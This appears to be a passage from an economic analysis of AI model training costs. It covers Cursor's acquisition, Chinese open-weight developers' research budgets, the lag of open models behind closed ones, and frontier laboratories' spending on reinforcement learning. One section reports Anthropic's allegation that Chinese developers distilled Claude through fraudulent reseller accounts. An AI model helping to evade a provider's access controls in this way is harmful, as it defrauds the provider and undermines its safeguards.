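Cursor's statement deserves some caution because it came in an announcement of a deal with a GPU supplier. The price alone could also explain the sale. Doolpa reports that Cursor had been in talks to raise more than $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation, and SpaceX's offer valued the company 20% higher.

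Cursor also did not have to sell itself to use Colossus. According to the same account, a summary of a Business Insider report, the original plan was an ordinary rental of tens of thousands of GPUs for Composer 2.5. Anthropic and Google also rent from SpaceX, even though they compete with it.

A model on the scale of Grok 4.5 would have been harder to train on rented GPUs. At the spring rental price for Blackwell chips, a one-year contract for 100,000 GPUs would have cost $3.6 billion, more than the minimum Cursor was hoping to raise. A few months would have cost much less, but hardly any providers were offering short leases on large clusters during the shortage, and SpaceX already had the GPUs.

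Cursor could instead have repeated its earlier method with a better free model. Moonshot released one in July that rivalled the leading closed models on key benchmarks. Nobody knows how a Composer 3 built on that model would have compared with Grok 4.5, and that comparison would be the best evidence for which reading is right. But the method would have left Cursor dependent on Moonshot's release dates, and Cassano had already said he hoped future versions would use Cursor's own base model.

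The purchase is also evidence that computing power alone doesn't secure a lead. SpaceX had more GPUs than almost anyone, but Advisor Perspectives notes that its AI business had won few business customers. SpaceX paid $60 billion for a company with a popular product and a team that knew how to train models on it. After the two companies began working together, Grok's score on Artificial Analysis' general index rose by 16 points to 54, according to Handy AI. That was still behind Fable 5 at 60, Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. It isn't possible to separate Cursor's contribution from that of the extra computing power.

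Cursor was unusual in other ways that limit what a typical small firm can learn from it. It had revenue from its coding product to spend on training, and investors willing to discuss adding billions more. It also had a stream of user data that rented computing can't supply. Cassano described a process called real-time RL, in which Cursor looks for signs that users were pleased or annoyed with the model's work, updates the weights and ships a new version every few hours. Real-time RL only works with a model that is already good enough for people to use.

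Cursor's popular product also depended on its competitors, because it sold access to their models. IDC (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI's withdrawal had reduced Cursor's direct access to OpenAI's models, and attributed this largely to the rivalry between Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Anthropic, which rents computing from SpaceX, continued to supply Cursor, plausibly because of that arrangement.

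## MiniMax, Z.ai and the cost of producing open-weight base models

Cursor took its base model from Moonshot, and Prime Intellect took INTELLECT-3's from Z.ai, so neither paid for the pre-training. The best evidence of what such models cost comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Each had spent well over $100 million on research computing in about a year, mostly on work other than the final training runs of the models they released. Both were losing money. Small developers' cheap training runs therefore depend on a few companies that give away their models even though their revenue does not yet cover the cost of producing them.

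### Research budgets in the listing documents

Denain and Wu took each company's spending on research computing from its listing documents and compared it with their own estimate of what the final training runs cost.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research computing | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 22.6% | 12.3% |
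| Implied cost of those runs | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $109 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" covers experiments at various sizes, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from that work as well as from the final run. But neither total is the cost of one base model, since each company trained several models, and MiniMax also makes a video generator, Hailuo.

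At $2 per GPU-hour, MiniMax's budget would rent about 8,000 GPUs for a year and Z.ai's about 12,000. MiniMax does rent its GPUs. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, it has no training clusters of its own, which it calls a "light-asset" strategy. Z.ai owns some hardware but relies mainly on outside computing services. Its $216 million covers only those services, so its total computing cost was somewhat higher. By renting, both companies avoided buying a data centre but still had nine-figure running costs.

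Z.ai's costs were also rising quickly. China Innovation Watch puts Z.ai's computing bill for the first half of 2025 at 1.145 billion yuan, or about $159 million. If that figure measures the same thing as Denain and Wu's total, nearly three quarters of the year's spending came in the second half. Z.ai's revenue in the first half was $27 million, about a sixth of its computing bill for that period.

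### From arithmetic to dollars

The research budgets come from company accounts, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu started from the FLOP that went into each model's training and converted them to dollars:

*cost* = *FLOP* / (*peak speed* × *utilisation* × 3,600) × *price per GPU-hour*

Peak speed is the number of FLOP a GPU could do per second if it were never idle, which is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for an H800. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

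Z.ai released GLM-4.6 in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 25% utilisation, that comes to 4.9 million GPU-hours, or $9.9 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15–35% in pre-training and prices of $1.50–3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, the same run would cost between $5.3 million and $25 million.

Denain and Wu turned these ranges into error bars by drawing 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, price and, where developers disclosed too little, FLOP. In each draw they applied the same utilisation and price to all the models, reasoning that both depend largely on market conditions at the time. Errors therefore don't cancel out between models, so the error bars are wider but probably reflect the uncertainty better.

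Hailuo 02, one of MiniMax's video models, is the largest source of uncertainty. Its training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median estimate of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models' final training runs, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. This understates the share for language models, because total spending still includes the research behind Hailuo.

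Denain and Wu also had to guess which spending went with which models. They assumed that spending comes about a quarter before a release, so they matched MiniMax's budget to the models it released in 2025. Including or excluding one large model would change the result noticeably.

The percentages are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP would probably differ. GPUs sit idle more often during experiments, between jobs or after a failed one, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run. The main finding still holds, because even the top of the interval for MiniMax without Hailuo is far below half.

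### What the companies spent on reinforcement learning

The estimates for final runs include RL but do not show it separately. The RL portion is also the least reliable, because nobody outside a company knows how fully it used its GPUs. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% for RL in their main text but give 1–10% in their appendix. The same RL run would cost twenty times as much at 1% utilisation as at 20%.

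A few developers have published the cost. MiniMax reported in its 2025 paper on M1, an open-weight reasoning model, that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800s, which would have cost $534,700 to rent. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each, nearly twice the GPU-hours of all the training that turned V3-Base into R1. MiniMax credited the low cost partly to a design that reduces the computation needed to generate long answers.

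M1's final RL run cost less than 0.4% of MiniMax's research computing budget for the year. Even if RL needed as much experimentation as the company's other work, so that the final run was only 22.6% of the total, M1's RL would have cost about $2.4 million. Dispersing the rollouts would have saved MiniMax only $27,000 on that run, at the 5% saving measured for a 32-billion-weight model.

RL's share has grown since R1, when RL and other post-training came to 5.5% of pre-training. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. Ten per cent of V3-Base's $5.3 million would be $530,000, almost the same as the cost of M1's RL. Cursor's further training for Composer 2.5 used 5.7 times as much compute as training the base model.

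### How followers save on experiments

A developer behind the frontier can copy what already works, so it should need fewer experiments. According to Epoch AI, methods spread when researchers publish, gossip or change jobs, and outsiders can also reconstruct a method from hints. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months.

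A rival's success also helps, because a company will spend more on an approach it knows can work. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

If followers skip many experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. MiniMax's 22.6% is higher than the 9.6% that Denain and Wu give for OpenAI in 2024, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share is almost the same as Z.ai's. The accounts therefore give little support to the claim that followers avoid most of the cost of experiments. The two companies might still be avoiding a great deal of it in dollars, because OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times as large as either of theirs.

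Copying a method also takes time. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, and open-weight releases make that easier. Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power by copying.

Training on a stronger model's outputs helps the follower more than the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation from frontier models can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities, and by much more in a narrow one.

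Distillation passes on some abilities better than others. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and a distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 92.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the distilled model scored 49.1%. Part of that gap exists because the smaller model can store fewer facts. A follower lab also can't teach its model long agentic tasks from written answers alone, and will probably still need its own environments and RL.

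### Anthropic's allegation against MiniMax

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers used resellers that spread the requests over many accounts.

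MiniMax's requests were mostly about agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic says it identified the company from request metadata and infrastructure, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also competes with MiniMax and supports export controls, which it argues such copying undermines. A report by the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gives some general support. According to its foreword, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs, but the foreword does not name MiniMax as one of them.

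If the allegation is true, the copying was very cheap. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. At Anthropic's price for Opus 4.8, $25 per million output tokens, they would cost $2.5 million, or under 2% of MiniMax's annual spending on research computing. Buying good tasks or running many more experiments would have cost far more.

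The alleged copying by DeepSeek is much smaller, at 150,000 exchanges. That is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so it could hardly account for most of a large model's ability. But Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude mark answers against rubrics, which would make Claude the grader for DeepSeek's own RL. Anthropic adds that such campaigns can generate tens of thousands of RL tasks, in which case the copying also reduces the cost of environments.

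The evidence for Z.ai is very thin. Denain and Wu mention a finding that its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but they give it little weight because a model can learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

A small firm that starts from an open-weight model may therefore benefit from three kinds of earlier spending: the developer's spending on training the model, its spending on experiments, and a closed laboratory's spending on the model whose outputs the developer trained on. Developers could lose access to those outputs, because closed laboratories can block suspicious accounts or keep their best models for selected customers.

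### How far behind open-weight models are

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. The lower figures come mostly from public tests and the higher ones from tests that include private questions.

Epoch AI's four-month average lag, given earlier, uses a generous rule. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of repeated resamples of the test results. When the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points was about as much as OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

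The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, judging it similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

CAISI rates models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. The difference was small in competition maths, where V4 Pro scored 97% on one test and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

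Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer open-weight model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported on the model's successor, GLM-5.3.

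| Date of estimate, 2026 | Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | Best available each day | General | 4 or 6 months |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Best available | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
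| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is the best evidence for a smaller gap. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see.

Kimi K3 matched the frontier in one kind of programming but was clearly behind on harder security work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the closed models.

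Estimates from the autumn differ on the trend. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's four-month estimate. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Such predictions are less certain than measurements of past models.

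All the lags in the table are backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes such lags from the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. If the leaders are speeding up, the forward-looking gap will be longer than the measured one. A small firm also needs time for its own training. If it downloads a base model that is six months behind and trains it for two months, it needs to add about eight months' worth of progress to draw level, and it can realistically hope to do that only in its own field.

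### Who pays for the releases

Investors cover most of the shortfall. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* puts MiniMax's losses at $1.3 billion over four years, although part of that is an accounting charge. Z.ai lost $330 million in the first half of 2025 alone. It planned to spend 70% of the money from its Hong Kong listing on research and development, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Both companies have since sought second listings in mainland China, which China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) links to the rising cost of computing and training.

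High share prices made it easy to raise more money in 2026. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing to $65 billion in July. At that price, new shares worth 1% of the company would raise $650 million, three times the research computing bill in its listing documents. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. The supply of GLM base models therefore depends a good deal on investors' willingness to keep funding the company.

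The Chinese state also contributes. The House Homeland Security Committee's report lists state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing among the supports for loss-making developers. It describes the releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress this. A developer can easily have commercial motives as well, since free weights attract users who may later pay for its hosted service.

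### Whether the supply will last

A major supplier of open-weight models can change course quickly, as Meta did. The leading open-weight models used to be almost always Meta's Llamas, but now they come from China (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*). In April 2026 Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, without the weights, though it said it would eventually offer open versions of its new generation.

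Alibaba, whose Qwen models were the starting point for most of the replications of 2025, no longer releases the weights of all its stronger models. Epoch AI lists two of them, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through Alibaba's own service. Alibaba still releases the weights of many others, so a small developer can get a Qwen base for a cheap experiment, though not always the best one.

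Other companies have moved toward open weights. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek's example. OpenAI released open weights in August 2025, and Google has continued to release its small Gemma models. But these companies keep their best models closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later as a closed model.

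The Chinese government could also cut off the supply of open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Moonshot nevertheless released Kimi K3's weights that month, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. US proposals to restrict Chinese models could have a similar effect on American firms.

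Developers seem more likely to tighten licence terms gradually than to stop releasing open weights suddenly. The House report's foreword mentions new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms would spare most small firms at first, but a firm whose product succeeded could owe fees for a model it had assumed was free. Developers also have more reason to charge as they approach the frontier, because customers will pay more for a model with few equals.

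If releases of open weights stopped, a small firm would keep its current base model, because developers can't recall downloaded weights, but that model would fall further behind the frontier. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose by about one point a month. At that pace, a year without new open weights would add about 12 points to a gap that averaged 8 in early 2026.

The firm could also pre-train a replacement. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, the base of both Composer models, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the assumptions used above for GLM-4.6, that would cost about $13 million in rented GPU time. If the firm spent as much on other research per dollar of final training as MiniMax did, the total would be $58 million. At Z.ai's ratio, it would be $106 million. The firm could probably spend less, since it would be making only one model and could use published research.

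Cursor could have afforded the $13 million, since repeating the base model's training would have added less than a fifth to the computing behind Composer 2.5. Prime Intellect's rental bill for INTELLECT-3 was about $1.5 million, and DeepScaleR's RL cost $4,500. If developers of that size lost access to free base weights, the added cost would be many times what they could save by using scattered GPUs. They would have to share the cost of a base model, find sponsors, as Ai2 has, or pay to license good weights from whoever still offered them.

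## Frontier laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning

A small developer with free base weights and cheap rollouts still has to compete with laboratories whose computing budgets grow three- or fourfold a year. The 36% cost saving that ECHO-2 achieved with a small model would offset about four months of that growth. Even where dispersed RL costs less than centralised RL, it can still cost far more than a small developer can pay.

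### From o1 to Grok 4

Laboratories rarely disclose how much RL they do. Most of the public evidence comes from a few launch charts that compare models without giving absolute amounts.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after o1, with a chart that put its training compute at ten times o1's. The presenters did not say which kind of training they meant, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it was almost certainly reinforcement learning. On the same chart, an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if the chart counted all training compute.

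In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart showing about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that GPT-5 had about ten times as much RL as o3, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Ord bases this on two tests where o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, just as o1 had needed about three times as many to match o3. A better base model could also explain why GPT-5 needed fewer tokens.

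| Model | RL compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 10 times o1's | OpenAI's chart, as Epoch AI reads it |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 140,000 H100-hours, under 1% of its base model's pre-training | Nvidia's disclosure |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About equal to its pre-training | xAI's chart |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Perhaps 10 times o3's | Ord's inference |

Outsiders need to know what o1 cost to convert OpenAI's ratios into dollars. Epoch AI substituted its estimate of DeepSeek-R1's cost, but DeepSeek's later disclosures showed that this estimate was far too high. If o1 cost about as much as R1, the laboratories had more room to scale up reinforcement learning cheaply than Epoch AI thought.

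The other evidence also suggests that early budgets were small. Nvidia's 140,000 GPU-hours would have cost $280,000 at $2 each, almost the same as R1's cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected spending to rise quickly to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

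Epoch AI pointed out that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. It expected RL to use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year, after which its growth would slow to that of overall training compute, about fourfold a year. Grok 4 seems to have been the first model to reach that level. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it. For their 2026 models, total spending on compute is the best guide to how much RL they could afford.

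### Computing budgets from 2024 to 2026

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. About $500 million of that went to final training runs for models it released, such as GPT-4.5.

OpenAI spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and running models for customers, which implies about $8 billion for research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

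Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so official accounts are now available. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of the year, and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) attributes $5.6 billion of it to the second quarter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, about three times the first quarter's figure. For 2025, press reports that Epoch AI compiled give $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for running models.

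| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | $5 billion (research only) | – |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion (planned, full year) | Almost $19 billion (nine months) |

None of these figures shows RL separately, but they allow a rough guess. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went to research (OpenAI's share in 2025), a tenth of that to final training runs (OpenAI's share in 2024), and half of that to RL (Grok 4's share), then final RL runs would have cost $250 million in the quarter, or $1 billion a year. Each share could easily be off by a factor of two for Anthropic, but the result is within the range Amodei predicted.

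If a small developer could achieve ECHO-2's largest saving on the same RL, the annual cost would fall from $1 billion to $640 million. Even without the cost of a base model or experiments, that is almost five times the $130 million that Prime Intellect raised in July.

Anthropic also rents nearly all of its computing, so renting does not set small developers apart from the leaders. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, about 5% of what it spent on computing. But it had signed seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The amended filing in November put its total spending commitments at $895.4 billion. Anthropic avoided buying data centres, but the capital barrier remains in the form of long contracts that only a company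 with enormous expected revenue can sign.

Those contracts also lower the price of computing. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on computing rented for short periods. Such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic can avoid this extra cost by committing $125.2 billion to five-year leases on dedicated data centres, which no start-up could do.

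Raising the money has not been hard so far. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It offered another 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would raise $56–63 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier computing.

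### How returns diminish within a run

How much a bigger budget helps depends on how a model's scores rise with more RL. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to their runs:

*score* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*)

*C* is the compute used so far, and *R*₀ is the score at the start. *A* is the ceiling, which the score would approach with unlimited compute. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off near *A*.

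A hypothetical run illustrates what scattered rollouts add at each stage. It has a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 80%, a *B* of 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. A 36% saving buys 1.56 times as much compute for the same money (1 / 0.64).

| GPU-hours the budget buys | Score | Score with 1.56 times the compute | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 56.6% | 6.6 |
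| 100,000 | 74.5% | 76.4% | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 79.4% | 79.6% | 0.2 |

Cheaper rollouts help most in the middle of the curve of performance against training compute. Near the curve's ceiling they add almost nothing, and the developer needs a training recipe or base model with a higher ceiling.

A better base model was the most effective change in the experiments. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a model using 17 billion parameters per token overtook one using 8 billion after a sixth of the RL compute. That is an 83% reduction, more than twice ECHO-2's best saving. A small developer would therefore gain more from the release of a better base model than from distributing its rollouts, even if RL were its only expense.

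The curve has described single runs well, but it can't be extrapolated very far. Khatri and colleagues measured scores on 1,000 problems of the same kind as the training problems, so a high ceiling on that test need not mean general ability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears so late that developers with limited compute never reach it. Before that point, a simpler rule, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fits about as well. Predictions from either rule were very reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in programming and planning, but frontier budgets have grown by factors of thousands.

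Under the simpler rule, 1.56 times the compute adds 19% as many points as a tenfold increase. OpenAI's chart shows o3's AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, or 15.5 points for each tenfold step. At that rate, scattered rollouts would add 3 points, slightly less than one question on a 30-question contest.

### Ten thousand times more RL

Ord's argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots o1's AIME score against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, the computing used to answer each question, which grows as the model reasons for longer. Increasing inference compute about a hundredfold raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from roughly 33% to 66%.

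The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord estimates that a developer needs 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. The rounded scores, taken literally, give about 4,300 times, but the o3 chart fits the larger figure fairly well.

RL was still good value at first because it made up so little of the total training cost. The table sets the cost of pre-training at 1 and increases the cost of RL tenfold at each step. Its last column applies ECHO-2's 36% saving to the entire cost of RL.

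| RL cost as a share of pre-training | Total cost | Increase from the previous row | Most that dispersal could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 3% |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times | 18% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times | 33% |

Moving from the first row to the second made a laboratory's model much better and raised total spending by 9%. Moving from the third row to the fourth multiplies total spending by 5.5 for a similar improvement. Dispersal saves the most in the last row, but the total there has grown by far more than dispersal can save.

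Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In late 2025 he expected a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase in RL to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which progress from RL would no longer be cheap. If he is right, leaders will soon find it very expensive to increase their lead through RL, and followers will have time to catch up.

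Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because it rests on slopes read from a few points on charts whose original axes had no numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of total compute. Better algorithms and tasks have probably made the slope steeper since then. Epoch AI cites one experiment in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with much less compute than o1 or o3.

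The estimate is very sensitive to that slope. If the RL line were twice as steep, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, because the developer would need two tenfold steps instead of four. Ord's figure is a reasonable reading of two OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, but a weak basis for predicting what RL costs now.

Progress since then has not slowed noticeably. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out about thirteen months later. That is a little over a point a month, much the same pace as from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This pace does not refute Ord, since larger base models and longer reasoning could have produced the gains. In 2025, Epoch AI named another possible limit, that laboratories might run out of suitable problems to train on.

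### The cost of running the finished model

Longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and that those extra tokens brought most of the improvement. A developer who gets a strong model cheaply through RL may therefore still pay a lot to run it.

Epoch AI agrees that these costs matter at first but expects them to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimated that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, because of smaller models trained on larger ones' outputs, shorter reasoning and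 better chips. Benchmarks may overstate how fast costs fall in real use, because models trained on another model's outputs tend to be brittle.

RL can also replace some of the spending on inference. By Ord's estimate, ten times as much RL lets a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens. Suppose a developer spends *R* on RL and *I* on running the model over its lifetime. Increasing RL tenfold costs another 9*R* and saves two thirds of *I*, so it pays off if:

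*I* > 13.5 × *R*

For more RL to pay off after a run the size of R1's, which cost $294,000, the developer would need to expect running costs of at least $4 million. After a $100 million run, the threshold would be $1.35 billion. OpenAI has about a billion users and spent roughly $8 billion on inference in 2025, so the larger investment could make sense for it. A firm with a few thousand customers would lose money on it. Leading laboratories therefore have a reason to buy more RL that is unrelated to the price of rollouts. The calculation treats running costs as fixed, and the threshold would be higher if they fell rapidly.

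Customers also pay for much of this computing. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing. A university group that trains a model and gives it away gets no income from it to spend on the next one.

Inference may stay scarce for a while. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, and demand about tenfold. Rollouts are a form of inference, so a shortage would also make RL more expensive for anyone renting compute.

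### What a 36% saving is worth in months

One way to judge a saving is to ask how long a leading laboratory takes to increase its budget by the same factor. If the saving is *s* and the laboratory's budget grows *g*-fold a year, then:

*months* = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*)

With a saving of 36% and fourfold growth, this gives 12 × 0.446 / 1.386, or 3.9 months. The table also includes a 20% saving, which is plausible for small models compared with a well-priced cluster, and the 4.6% saving that ECHO-2 achieved with a 32-billion-weight model.

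| Growth of the leader's budget | 36% saving | 20% saving | 4.6% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 4.9 months | 2.4 months | 16 days |
| 4-fold a year | 3.9 months | 1.9 months | 12 days |
| 10-fold a year | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 7 days |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, so the first two rows reflect current growth rates. RL budgets grew more than tenfold a year while they were small. From o1 to o3 they grew tenfold in about four months, and at that pace growth would have offset a 36% saving in just over three weeks.

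Even four months is a generous estimate, because the 36% saving applies only to rollouts and the learner. If these make up half of a developer's costs, the overall saving is 18%, equivalent to seven or eight weeks. The calculation also assumes that the leader doesn't disperse its own work, but Anthropic already has software, which it says took years to build, that moves work between several cloud companies and four kinds of chip.

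The gap in budgets is much larger than the saving. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending is about $40 billion, roughly 300 times Prime Intellect's funding round. A budget growing fourfold a year takes 4.1 years to increase by that factor. If Prime Intellect spent the whole round on RL in a single year and saved 36%, it would be 3.8 years behind Anthropic instead of 4.1.

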